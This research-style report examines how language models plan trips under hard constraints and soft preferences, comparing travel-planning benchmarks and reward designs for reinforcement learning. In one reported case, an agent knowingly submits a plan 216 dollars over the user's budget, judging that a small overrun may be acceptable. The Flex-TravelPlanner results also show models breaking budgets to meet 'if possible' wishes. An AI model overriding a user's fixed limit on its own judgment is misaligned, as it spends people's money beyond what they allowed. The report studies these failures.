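# Combining constraint checks and preference rewards when language models plan trips and calendars

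## The two kinds of requirement in a plan, and how models are trained on them

A language model that plans a trip or fills a calendar must meet some requirements and should satisfy others as far as it can. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable, such as a spending limit or a fixed date. A *soft preference* is a wish that makes one acceptable plan better than another, such as a quiet hotel or a meeting time that leaves the lunch hour free. A computer program can usually check whether a plan stays under a spending limit, but preferences are harder to score because people state them loosely or leave them out. Researchers now train language models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes plans, each plan receives a numerical reward, and training makes plans with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from constraint checks,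 from a score for how well the plan suits the user, or from a *hybrid reward* that combines the two. Researchers have not settled how best to combine them, and most of the evidence comes from travel planning.

Suppose a couple ask for a three-day trip for two, costing no more than 1,700 dollars, with an Italian dinner one evening. They also want a relaxed pace but don't say so. The three days, the two travellers and the 1,700 dollars are hard constraints. The Italian dinner is a *stated preference* because they asked for it, but most couples would still take a good trip without it. The relaxed pace is an unstated preference. Some hard constraints also go unstated because they apply to any trip: the hotel has to exist, the flight has to run on that date, and the travellers have to get home.

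A program with access to prices can add up fares, rooms and meals for two people and compare the total with 1,700 dollars. It can also look up whether the restaurant on the second evening is labeled "Italian". Any procedure that decides whether a plan meets a requirement is a *verifier*, and a plan that passes every hard check applied to it is *feasible*. A feasible plan may still not work as a trip, because feasibility depends on which checks somebody thought to write.

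A database has no field for a relaxed pace. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a travel benchmark built around traveller profiles, turns it into rules. If the profile calls for a relaxed pace, a plan gets full marks when its busiest day has at most three attractions, half marks for four and nothing for five or more. Other rules check for an active day of no more than ten hours, a start no earlier than eight in the morning, an end by nine in the evening, and a block of rest. Chen and colleagues chose these cut-offs themselves, and acknowledge that the tourism research they cite supports measuring things like fatigue and comfort but does not supply exact thresholds. To cover what the rules miss, they have a language model play the traveller and rate each activity from 1 to 5 on things like tiredness and time pressure.

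Both kinds of number are *preference scores*, and both depend on information about what the traveller likes. If a couple have never told anyone that they like slow holidays, a scorer cannot judge a plan by that preference. In Trip+, this information is in the profile, which the planning model can read. *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, likewise annotates its 800 tasks with keywords for an implied traveller persona and keeps them separate from the hard constraints on group size, budget and number of days.

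### What TravelPlanner checks

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that set the pattern for this research, does not measure pace. It contains 1,225 travel requests and a closed database of nearly four million records, about 3.8 million of them flights and the rest driving distances, restaurants, attractions, lodgings and cities. A model searches the database with a handful of tools and then writes an itinerary. Much of the data is synthetic. The team priced each flight by multiplying its distance by a random factor, and took restaurants from a real dataset but assigned their cities and cuisine labels at random.

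Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. Easy requests involve one traveller and essentially just a budget. Medium requests have two to eight travellers and add one more constraint, on cuisine, room type or house rules such as whether pets may stay. Hard requests draw three constraints from a pool that also includes transport. The couple's request would count as medium if we left out their unspoken wish for a slow pace. Twenty graduate students wrote a working plan for every request, so each has at least one solution, and the team then reset each budget using the cost of that plan. The original budgets might have been too generous, and a tighter budget leaves fewer plans that fit.

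Eight of the checks concern what Xie and colleagues call commonsense:

- every place and flight in the plan appears in the database;
- no essential piece is missing, such as a bed for the night;
- each day's activities lie in that day's city;
- the route between cities makes sense;
- no restaurant appears twice;
- no attraction appears twice;
- the means of transport do not conflict, as a flight out and a drive home in one's own car would;
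- each stay meets the lodging's minimum number of nights.

Five more checks, called hard constraints, cover what the user asked for: budget, room rule, room type, cuisine and transport. This report also counts the commonsense checks as hard constraints, since a plan with an invented flight is useless whatever it costs. Scripts run the checks, but the plan is written in ordinary prose, so a language model first has to extract the hotels, meals and flights into a structured form. If it makes an error, a sound plan can fail the checks.

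The benchmark's *micro pass rate* is the number of checks passed divided by the number applied, pooled over all plans. Its *macro pass rate* is the share of plans that pass every check in a category. If one plan passes all ten checks in a category and another passes six of ten, the micro rate is 80% and the macro rate is 50%. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that satisfy every commonsense and user constraint.

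In 2024 the strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, produced passing plans for six of the 1,000 test requests, a final pass rate of 0.6%. The rate rose to 4.4% when the model was given the relevant information instead of having to search for it. Reinforcement learning has since raised the final pass rate on the test requests to 56.9% in *Planner-R1* (2025) and 62.8% in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

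The gap between the two rates is the finding that has lasted. GPT-4-Turbo passed 63.3% of the commonsense checks, yet only 2.0% of its plans passed all eight. Xie and colleagues concluded that models fail to consider several constraints together, but simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gap. If each check had a 63.3% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 2.6% of plans would pass all eight. When the model was given the information, it passed 80.6% of the checks. The same calculation then predicts that 17.8% of plans would pass all eight, and 15.2% did. Because a plan fails if it misses any one check, a model can score badly with moderate failure rates on single checks, even if it is not especially bad at handling constraints together.

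### "Hard" as a name for whatever the benchmark checks

TravelPlanner's five hard constraints include cuisine and room type, which in ordinary life are often just preferences. They are hard constraints here because each request began as a structured record, with fields such as budget, cuisine and room type, which GPT-4 then turned into a natural-sounding message. The checks stayed the same however GPT-4 worded the request. In one request, for five people going to Colorado, pet-friendly lodging is "a must", the travelers are "hoping to find" four cuisines, and entire rooms "would be ideal". A human travel agent would hear three different strengths of demand, but the benchmark applies a pass-or-fail check to each, and a plan that misses any one of them fails.

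This is common. In *ASTOR*, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) sorted the constraints in the 180 validation requests by their wording, excluding those, like the budget, that they always treated as hard. Words such as "must", "require" and "need" marked a requirement; "should" and "plan to" marked a strong preference; "prefer", "would like" and "hope" marked a weak one. Of 240 constraints, 124 were preferences and 116 were requirements. This probably undercounts preferences, because the stronger word takes priority when two occur together. For example, one validation request includes the phrase "We would prefer to avoid any flights", which the rule should classify as a requirement because it contains "avoid". *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025), which reuses the same data, makes preferences explicit by phrasing its cuisine requests with "if possible", and tests what models do when these requests conflict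 with the budget.

A "hard constraint pass rate" on TravelPlanner combines two quite different failures, overspending and choosing the wrong food, so training a model on it penalises both equally.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a fixed limit as a preference. In one failure that Xie and colleagues reproduce, a traveller going from Detroit to San Diego has a budget of 3,000 dollars. The agent correctly calculates that its plan costs 3,247 dollars and swaps in cheaper meals until the total reaches 3,216. It then submits the plan, reasoning that a small overrun may be acceptable.

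Researchers in classical AI planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, made this distinction long before language models existed. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli say that a plan must satisfy the goal but may or may not satisfy the preferences. Their example is a traveller who has to get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If no taxi is available, the traveller drives, but if the taxi were a hard constraint, no plan would exist. Preferences help choose among the plans that reach the goal, and there are usually many. A trip with three legs and ten ways of covering each has a thousand possible plans, including walking the whole way. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how a programmer can add a user's preferences as extra rules alongside those that encode the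 planning problem. TravelPlanner, by contrast, treats a preference like the taxi as part of the goal, which a plan must satisfy.

### Training against a verifier

The older way to train a language model by reinforcement learning uses a *reward model*, a second network that typically learns from comparisons between answers to the same question and then scores new answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. An answer earns a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and the parts of a travel plan that a program can check.

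Wu and colleagues applied it to TravelPlanner. They generated more than ten thousand new requests in the benchmark's style and used about a thousand of them in a standard reinforcement-learning run. The model wrote eight plans for each request, searching the database as it went. A language model then converted every plan into structured form, and scripts ran the checks. The reward was based on the micro rates, the macro results or the plan's final success. A plan in a broken format received zero reward.

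Their training rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what to expect for that request. Earlier methods trained another network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO samples several answers to the same request and uses their average. The *advantage* of plan *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

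$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of plans in the group. Training raises the probability of plans with a positive advantage and lowers that of plans with a negative one. Every word of a plan receives the same advantage, so when a plan fails because of its restaurant, training also lowers the probability of its well-chosen hotel.

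Here are four imaginary plans for the couple that all pass the commonsense checks. The reward is 1 if a plan also passes the budget and cuisine checks, and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Cost | Italian dinner | Attractions per day | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,640 | yes | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| B | $1,580 | yes | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| C | $1,790 | yes | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | $1,610 | no | 2 | 0 | −1 |

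The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are plus and minus one. Training encourages plans A and B equally, even though B would exhaust the couple. Plan C breaks the budget and plan D only lacks the Italian dinner, but training discourages them equally. If the couple would happily eat French food instead, D is a better plan than B, but the model learns to prefer B.

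The division matters as well. Had only plan A passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A would get an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. A lone success earns a bigger push than one of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, lists this among the biases of GRPO: requests that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails produce larger advantages. The effect on the whole update is milder than those figures suggest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards the update for one request equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the passing answers and the average direction that favours the failing ones. For *k* passes among *G* plans the standard deviation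 is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is 0.43 for one pass in four and 0.5 for two. An evenly split group still carries the most weight. Without the division the multiplier would be σ², and the lopsided group would count for 75% as much as the even one instead of 87%.

When all the plans pass, or all fail, the standard deviation is zero and the request contributes nothing. If the model passes a given request with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. If a model succeeded 0.6% of the time on every request, which was GPT-4-Turbo's overall rate in 2024, about 95% of its groups of eight would contain no successful plan. This is one reason trainers rarely start from an untrained planner. Wu and colleagues first trained their models to imitate successful plans, after which the largest, with seven billion parameters, passed 19.7% of the test requests. At that rate,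 the formula gives about 17% of groups contributing nothing. The true share would be higher, because plans for easy requests tend to all pass and plans for difficult ones tend to all fail. In a large set of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. Partial credit helps when every plan in a group fails. If the reward is the fraction of checks passed, a plan that passes nine out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes six, so the model can still learn from the group.

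Partial credit does nothing for groups in which every plan passes. These groups become common as a model improves, and they are where the couple's preference for a relaxed pace could decide between plans. Pace can only have an influence there if the reward includes a preference score. Because the formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, even small differences in that score can produce large advantages. Suppose four feasible plans each earn 1 for passing the checks, plus preference scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.49. The mean is 1.505 and the standard deviation about 0.011, so the advantages are −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34. The gap of 0.03 between the best and worst plans now affects training more strongly than the gap between passing and failing did in the table. If the score is accurate to the hundredth, the model learns something about pace, but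 if differences that small are noise, they affect training just as strongly.

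## Why plans honour stated preferences and still cannot be carried out

Suppose a model gives the couple plan C from the table above. They fly on the right dates, eat at a restaurant labelled "Italian" on the second evening and see three attractions a day. The flights cost 720 dollars for the two of them, the hotel 540, meals 410 and taxis 120. No single cost looks extravagant, but the total is 1,790 dollars and the couple have 1,700, so they can't afford the trip even though it includes the dinner they asked for.

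Researchers have explained failures like this in several ways, which call for different remedies. If plans fail simply because they must pass many checks, a trainer can work on whichever check fails most often. But the reward has to be designed to train models to put the budget first if they overspend because they treat a dinner as more important.

### Many checks, each usually passed

GPT-4-Turbo's results showed that failures on single checks add up. If a plan had an independent 95% chance of passing each of TravelPlanner's thirteen checks, it would pass all of them only about 51% of the time. For 90% of plans to pass every check, the chance of passing each one would have to be about 99.2%.

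This arithmetic can produce the couple's situation without any bias towards food. The Italian dinner is one of the thirteen checks, so 95% of plans would include it, and so would about 90% of the plans that fail. Most failed plans would also meet any other single requirement, including the budget.

*TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pass rate for every check, so its results can be used to test the arithmetic. The benchmark is built from nearly 4,000 online travel agency itineraries for trips to 40 Chinese cities. A language model turned each itinerary into a traveller's request with dates, a budget, a price range for meals and preferred kinds of food and sights. The 703 test requests cover trips of two to seven days. Models were given the relevant information, including every place in the original itinerary, so they did not have to search for it.

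Scripts checked that everything in a plan exists in the database and that nothing essential is missing, and 96.6% of GPT-4o's plans passed both checks. Five further checks, which Shen and colleagues call rationality, were much harder to pass. The table gives the percentage of plans that passed each one. The row of products gives the combined pass rate expected if the checks were independent.

| Check | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
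|---|---|---|---|
| No restaurant appears twice | 98.9 | 98.6 | 73.8 |
| Meal prices fall in the requested range | 36.3 | 44.0 | 48.8 |
| No attraction appears twice | 99.7 | 99.9 | 91.5 |
| Visits last as long as recommended | 65.0 | 64.2 | 61.5 |
| Total stays within budget | 68.1 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| Product of the five rates | 15.8 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| Plans that passed all five | 15.1 | 22.6 | 20.5 |

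GPT-4o's micro rate, the average of its five figures, is 76.7%. If all five checks had that rate, the predicted macro rate would be 26.5%. Multiplying the five separate rates gives 21.4%, which is closer to the 22.6% observed. Unequal rates always have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average, so a prediction based on the micro rate alone is too high.

*TourPlanner* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reran GPT-4o on the same benchmark and reported a micro rate of 73.3% and a macro rate of 21.9%. If plans pass each of five checks independently 73.3% of the time, they should pass all five 21.2% of the time, which is close to the reported macro rate. However, the paper says a plan must meet five criteria and then lists six, the extra one being a suitable time of day for each visit. With six independent checks, the predicted macro rate would be 15.5%, noticeably below GPT-4o's result.

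The checks may not be independent even when the macro rate closely matches the product. Failures can cluster because some requests are harder than others. GPT-4o passed all five checks on 28.8% of trips of two or three days, but on only 16.3% of longer ones. Clustering pushes the macro rate above the product because the failures fall on fewer plans. Checks can also conflict, as when a restaurant expensive enough for the requested price range uses up the budget, and this pushes the macro rate below the product. The two effects may cancel out for GPT-4o, but clustering seems to dominate for o1-mini, which invented or confused places in about a fifth of its plans. Errors like that could make a plan fail several checks at once.

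The separate rates also show where the failures are. If GPT-4o had kept meal prices in range in 98.6% of plans and changed nothing else, the product of the rates would have risen from 21% to 48%. Shen and colleagues got 98.6% for meal prices from the smaller GPT-4o mini by having it plan in stages: transport first, then a ranking of attractions, then restaurants and a hotel near the attractions. Its macro rate was 63.7%, compared with 6.7% when it wrote the whole plan at once.

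Arithmetic explains most of the gap between the micro and macro rates, but not why GPT-4o gets meal prices wrong in more than half its plans. It also doesn't show how well a plan suits the traveller. Language-model judges rated GPT-4o's plan above the original itinerary for 12.9% of requests, and a trained reward model scored it higher for 22.3%. Only 7.5% of its plans passed every check and also beat the original on at least one of these measures. This comparison favours the original, because the request was written to match it.

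### One lookup for a dinner, every price for a budget

A model can satisfy a couple's wish for Italian food by scheduling one restaurant labelled Italian on one evening, and changes to the flights or hotel don't affect that choice. Staying within the budget is harder because the total cost depends on every fare, room and meal. A model that writes the plan from the first day to the last commits most of the money before it has a total.

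*Flex-TravelPlanner* treats the budget as a global constraint and room rules, room type and cuisine as local ones. On 120 requests with both kinds, GPT-4o met 66% of the local constraints but kept to the budget in 52% of plans. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 57% and 44%.

Flex-TravelPlanner then gave the models the same constraints over two turns. When the budget came in the second turn, GPT-4o kept to it 63% of the time and Llama 67%. When the budget came first and a local constraint followed, the rates dropped to 47% and 45%. Revising a plan for the later local constraint took it over budget more often than it brought an overspent plan back under. The local pass rate was 62% or 63% in either order.

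We would expect this if local changes disturb a total that the model doesn't recompute. Alternatively, models might pay more attention to whatever they read last, but then local constraints should also benefit from coming last, and they didn't. This argument is limited because the local rate pools up to three constraints per request, and only one of them arrived late.

*Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer stronger evidence. It classes five of TravelPlanner's thirteen checks as global and eight as local. Its method, DPPM, uses separate model calls to plan transport, lodging, attractions and meals, each under its own constraints, and then merges the partial plans. With this method, DeepSeek-R1's final pass rate on TravelPlanner's validation requests rose from 17.8% to 87.2%.

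But besides changing the scope of each call, Lu and colleagues added programs that check every piece and every merged plan. The model tries again when a check fails, and the system works through combinations of candidate pieces until one passes. With DeepSeek-V3, direct planning produced passing plans for 6.7% of requests, an older method that only feeds errors back to the model did so for 57.8%, and DPPM did so for 76.7%. Feedback therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The last 19 percentage points could come from splitting the task or from trying more combinations.

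The TripTailor table doesn't fit the scope explanation well. Avoiding a repeated restaurant means looking across the whole trip, and GPT-4o did it in 98.6% of plans. Checking a meal price takes only one lookup, yet GPT-4o met the meal-price requirement less often than the budget requirement. One reason may be that every restaurant has to fall in the price range. If a short trip has six meals, a model that gets each one right 87% of the time will get all six right only about 44% of the time. So a requirement on single items can be as hard to meet as one on the whole plan.

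The plans did worse on qualities of the whole itinerary that no script checks. Shen and colleagues found that consecutive stops were an average of 7.3 kilometres apart in a straight line in the real itineraries and 17.1 kilometres apart in GPT-4o's. Each stop might be a reasonable choice on its own, but the traveller would spend the day crossing the city.

### How much the prices influence the plan

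A model might also overspend because the prices in the prompt have little influence on what it writes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, measured that influence. They took a plan that a model had written, blanked out part of the prompt, and calculated how much less likely the model became to write the same plan. For part *i* of the prompt *X* and item *j* of the plan *Y*, the attribution score is

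$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

where $\hat{X}_i$ is the prompt with part *i* blanked. If the model becomes much less likely to choose a hotel once its price disappears, the price influenced the choice. A score near zero means that the model would have picked the hotel anyway.

Xie and colleagues ran the test on TravelPlanner and on BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which the model restacks blocks under rules such as not picking up a block while holding another. On a scale where 100 would mean that the constraints dominated the plan, every model scored below 25. In Llama 3.1 70B on TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only attribute that contributed more than minimally. This closely resembles the couple's case, where the "Italian" label influenced the plan and the prices hardly mattered. The traveller's request also had less influence on later days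 of a plan than on earlier ones, and the models did worse on longer trips.

Constraints can matter even when their attribution scores are low. When Xie and colleagues removed the rules from the BlocksWorld prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%. The test may also underestimate how much a model uses a budget, because a hotel's price matters only if it could take the total over the limit, while a cuisine label is a reason to choose a particular restaurant. A perfect planner with money to spare could ignore the exact budget and get a low score. The attribution results cover only open models from 2024, because OpenAI did not give outsiders enough access to calculate the scores for its models.

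The same team added a summary of the constraints to the prompt, but this raised GPT-4o's final pass rate only from 7.8% to 8.3%. Fine-tuning the model on TravelPlanner's 45 training examples raised the rate to 25.0%. With fine-tuning, the share of plans that passed all the commonsense checks rose from 31.1% to 68.9%, but the share that met all the user's own constraints rose only from 31.1% to 39.4%. A model can learn once that it shouldn't repeat a restaurant, because rules like this are the same for every trip, but it has to read constraints such as the budget or room type from each new prompt.

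### "If possible" against the budget

Perhaps models consider both the budget and the user's preferences but rank them wrongly. Flex-TravelPlanner includes 134 scenarios designed to test this. The model first plans a trip under a budget. The user then adds a wish, such as trying a certain cuisine at least twice "if possible", or eating at restaurants above a certain rating. The budget is below the lowest cost of meeting the wish and the other local constraints, so the model can't satisfy everything. The words "if possible" make clear that the budget takes priority over the wish.

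In the Flex-TravelPlanner tests, GPT-4o broke the budget to satisfy a low-priority preference in 59% of scenarios, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 61.9%. Flex-TravelPlanner concludes that models struggle to put hard constraints ahead of low-priority preferences.

Their other experiment weakens that conclusion. When a local constraint followed the budget and the two were compatible, GPT-4o still missed the budget 53% of the time and Llama 55%. The conflict therefore adds only six or seven percentage points to an already high failure rate. The comparison is rough, because the requests differ and the conflict scenarios have tighter budgets. But a model that can't keep a running total will overspend whatever its priorities are. A better test would use the same requests with the budget raised just enough to cover the wish. If the models then kept to the budget, wrong priorities would be the likely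 cause of the original overspending.

Some failures clearly involve priorities. One TravelPlanner agent identified its plan as 216 dollars over budget and submitted it anyway, so more prompting about arithmetic would not have helped.

### Newer models that meet the limits and miss the best plan

The experiments so far mostly use models from 2024. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used models from 2025 and early 2026 and found almost the opposite pattern, in which plans usually met the hard constraints but often did poorly on a preference the user stated.

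The benchmark has 281 tasks about planning trips to American national parks. About half need only a hotel. The others also need flights, and some need a permit as well, whose available dates determine the rest of the plan. GPT-5 simulates the user and reveals some constraints only as the conversation goes on. The simulated user also says what to optimise, either a single figure such as the total price or a wish list of features such as a gym, a restaurant and an airport shuttle.

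Since the database is fixed, a program can list every combination of bookings, remove those that break a constraint and rank the rest. In one task, a traveller wants the cheapest four-day trip from New York to Yosemite in August for under 1,500 dollars. Of the 1,800 feasible packages, the cheapest costs 1,160.50 dollars. A package at 1,490 dollars that meets the other constraints would be feasible but a poor answer. Qin and colleagues count a plan as optimal if it ranks in the top 5% of feasible packages, or in the top 10% on a looser measure.

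The leading commercial models met every hard constraint in 70 to 90% of tasks but reached the optimal group, the top 10% of feasible packages, in only 20 to 60%. That is still well above the 10% expected from picking a feasible package at random.

Qin and colleagues attribute the gap to too little search. Fewer than 2% of tool calls by GPT-5 and the Claude models contained errors, so incorrect calls can't explain the gap. Stronger models made more distinct valid calls and retrieved more distinct offers. In one conversation about a cheap trip to Yellowstone, GPT-5 checked which dates fell midweek, when fares are lower, and sampled flights across the month. Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without giving a reason and booked a hotel for the wrong nights.

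Searching more isn't enough, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct calls for a task, and when it did, it was less likely to find one of the best plans, seemingly because it had trouble comparing so many offers. When it could write Python scripts that called the same tools, it searched widely much more often without losing accuracy, and its rate of top-10% plans rose from 57% to 66%. Code can loop over every date and sort the results by price, so the improvement could come from wider search, better comparison, or both.

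COMPASS still shows the older pattern of broken constraints. Pass rates fell as hard constraints increased, and most models dropped sharply beyond seven. Small open models often found no feasible plan once a task included flights. Stronger models still met the constraints on those tasks but failed to optimise. A model's capability therefore partly determines whether a benchmark shows broken budgets or mediocre plans.

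### Trips that meet the request and exhaust the traveller

Trip+ tests wishes that the user never puts in the request. Chen and colleagues ran 18 models through 153 conversations, in which travellers change their minds, bad weather arrives or requests conflict. The planning model sees the traveller's profile but not the rules that turn it into a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall plan quality. Its scores were:

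| What the score covers | Score | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | 0.90 | Share of the stated requirements that a plan meets |
| Soft preferences | 0.64 | Marks of 1, 0.5 or 0 under rules drawn from the profile |
| Comfort and pace only | 0.39 | The same marks for pacing, local travel and weather |
| Simulated traveller | 0.51 | Ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |

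The language model that plays the traveller gives the last score, based on the profile, the local conditions and a minute-by-minute record of the itinerary. It rates tiredness, time pressure, cost, exposure to weather and crowds, and match with the traveller's interests, skipping any aspect for which it has no evidence. If the average rating is *s*, the score is (*s* − 1)/4. Four small models from different companies score each plan separately, and the benchmark uses the median. Gemini's 0.51 corresponds to a rating of about 3, which the instructions define as acceptable with visible trade-offs.

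The four judges agree moderately on how to rank the planning models, with an average rank correlation of 0.65. Human reviewers examined 50 itineraries and found 93% of the judges' ratings consistent with the evidence and the scoring guide. They also found some odd ratings, such as a low mark for time pressure because an activity began at 09:02, which the judge called an early start. None of the reviewers had taken the trips. The scores barely separate the 18 models, since the best and worst differ by only 0.04, less than a fifth of a point on the original scale.

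Gemini's scores of 0.90 for hard constraints and 0.39 for pace in the table can't be compared directly, because the first is based on requirements that a plan either meets or misses, while the second depends on cut-offs that Chen and colleagues chose. If they had allowed a relaxed traveller four attractions a day instead of three, the pace score would probably be higher for the same plans. They flagged some pace-related burden in 99% of Gemini's valid plans, so the flag barely helps to identify which plans are worse.

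The planning instructions also favour the hard constraints by directing the model to satisfy explicit requirements first and use the profile for personalisation. They call for lunch and dinner on every full day of sightseeing. A day that starts at nine and ends with dinner at eight lasts eleven hours, so a plan for a relaxed traveller loses half the marks for length of day. The model could start the day later, but the instructions leave little room for a slow day.

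The hard-constraint score of 0.90 makes the plans look better than they are because it is an average over requirements. Of Gemini's valid plans, 24% contained an error in a transport requirement, so at least that share missed something the user had asked for. Errors with attractions appeared in 17% of plans and errors with meals in 10%. If the three kinds of error were independent, only about 57% of plans would avoid all of them, by the same arithmetic that applied to GPT-4o, a much weaker model.

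### Whether one account fits both patterns

One explanation that would cover both the older and the newer failures is that models do best on requirements that are stated and local, and worse on those that are unstated or depend on the whole plan. The Italian dinner is stated and local, the budget is stated but plan-wide, and the relaxed pace is both unstated and plan-wide. COMPASS fits this explanation if optimisation counts as an extreme case of a plan-wide requirement, because to know that a trip is the cheapest, a model has to compare it with trips that aren't in the plan.

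The Trip+ results contradict part of this account. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 0.95 on budgets, dates, hotels and party size, but 0.84 on restaurants, 0.82 on transport and 0.81 on attractions. If local requirements were always the easiest to meet, it should have scored higher on restaurants than on budgets.

Results on Trip+ may differ from those on Flex-TravelPlanner for several reasons. Trip+ requires every plan to end with a costed summary of transport, lodging, meals and tickets, so the model has to write down a total that GPT-4o may never have calculated in Flex-TravelPlanner. The budgets in Trip+ may also be looser. Its restaurant requirements can be demanding too, such as finding the highest-rated place near a certain sight, which means searching a list and comparing its entries.

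These exceptions suggest that "local" and "plan-wide" are only approximate labels. Difficulty seems to depend more on how many facts a model has to find and combine to tell whether a requirement is met, and on how much room for error it has. A loose budget with a written total and a restaurant with a given label are easy, while a tight budget and a price range that applies to every meal are hard. This revised account was made to fit the results described here, so it needs a new test.

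Tightening the budgets in Trip+ to just above the cost of the cheapest feasible plan would help test why budgets are hard to meet. If Gemini still scored 0.95, the difficulty could not come from having to combine many prices or from a narrow margin. Removing the required cost summary would show whether writing down the total explains the high score.

The simplest experiment on unstated wishes would be to state the couple's preference for a relaxed pace in the request. If adding "no more than three attractions a day" raised the pace score to the level of the other hard constraints, the low score would mostly reflect what the model had been told to put first. If the score stayed near 0.39, the model would be failing at pace even when asked for it directly. Trip+ has some indirect evidence that Gemini does fairly well on some wishes that appear only in the profile. If all four families of soft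 preference applied to every plan, the three besides comfort and pace, which mostly concern single choices such as the type of train or the price of a hotel, would average about 0.72.

COMPASS could provide another test of the revised account, because its users ask for two kinds of optimisation, the most features from a wish list and the lowest total price. A model can count wish-list features one hotel at a time, but the total price depends on the dates, the flight and the hotel together. The account therefore predicts that, when a task includes flights, models come closer to the best plan on wish lists than on total price. If they did equally well on both, the number of facts to combine would not explain the gap between feasible and optimal plans.

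## The case for rewarding only what can be checked

A trainer can penalise a model for overspending without knowing why it overspends. Some researchers build the whole reward from program checks, such as whether the plan stays within budget, and don't score how much the traveller would enjoy the trip.

People who would reward only what can be checked argue mainly that an infeasible plan is useless, however pleasant it sounds. A couple who want three slow days at a quiet hotel can't use a plan if the hotel doesn't exist or the trip costs 90 dollars more than they have. Good writing can hide such faults. Drawing on earlier planning research, *TREK* treats plausible language as weak evidence that a plan will work. The best system on *TREK*'s tasks produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable ones.

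Checks also suit the scale of reinforcement learning. In the standard run by Wu and colleagues, the model went through 1,000 requests five times and wrote eight plans each time, or 40,000 plans in all. A script can score that many plans, which no panel of travellers could do, and it gives the same plan the same score every time. Appealing prose doesn't change the total the script computes, whereas a language-model judge may respond to wording or make odd judgements, such as when the Trip+ judge treated a 09:02 start as early.

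Converting plans into structured form at that scale also requires a cheap language model, so Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp instead of GPT-4o. *Planner-R1*, from a team at LinkedIn, avoids the conversion by requiring the planner to write its itinerary in a fixed data format that scripts can read.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing success

The Planner-R1 reward has five terms, which the trainer can switch on or off:

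$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\,(\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 h + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 H + \lambda_5 P)$$

Here *c* is the share of commonsense checks the plan passes and *h* is the share of the user's constraints it meets. *C* is 1 if the plan passes every commonsense check and 0 otherwise, *H* does the same for the user's constraints, and *P* is 1 only if the plan passes everything. The factor in front is 1 if the plan is in the required format and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted plan gets no reward.

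In stage 1 all five weights are 1. Stage 2 drops the two shares, and stage 3 keeps only *P*. The couple's request involves eight commonsense checks plus the budget and the Italian dinner, so their plans would earn:

| Plan | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all ten checks | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Over budget, otherwise sound | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Over budget and repeats a restaurant | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |

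A plan that passes every check earns the maximum reward at every stage, and every TravelPlanner request has at least one such plan. Planner-R1 therefore describes the extra terms as guidance that leaves the goal unchanged. The extra terms still affect what a model learns before it reaches that goal, because all failed plans earn the same reward in stage 3.

The LinkedIn team pooled TravelPlanner's 225 training and validation requests and trained on 180 of them. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models searched the database themselves and had a calculator. The team trained each setting five times, for 500 steps per run. The table gives final pass rates on the 1,000 test requests, with 95% confidence intervals.

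| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Stage 1 throughout | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Stage 2 throughout | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Stage 3 throughout | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| All three in turn | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

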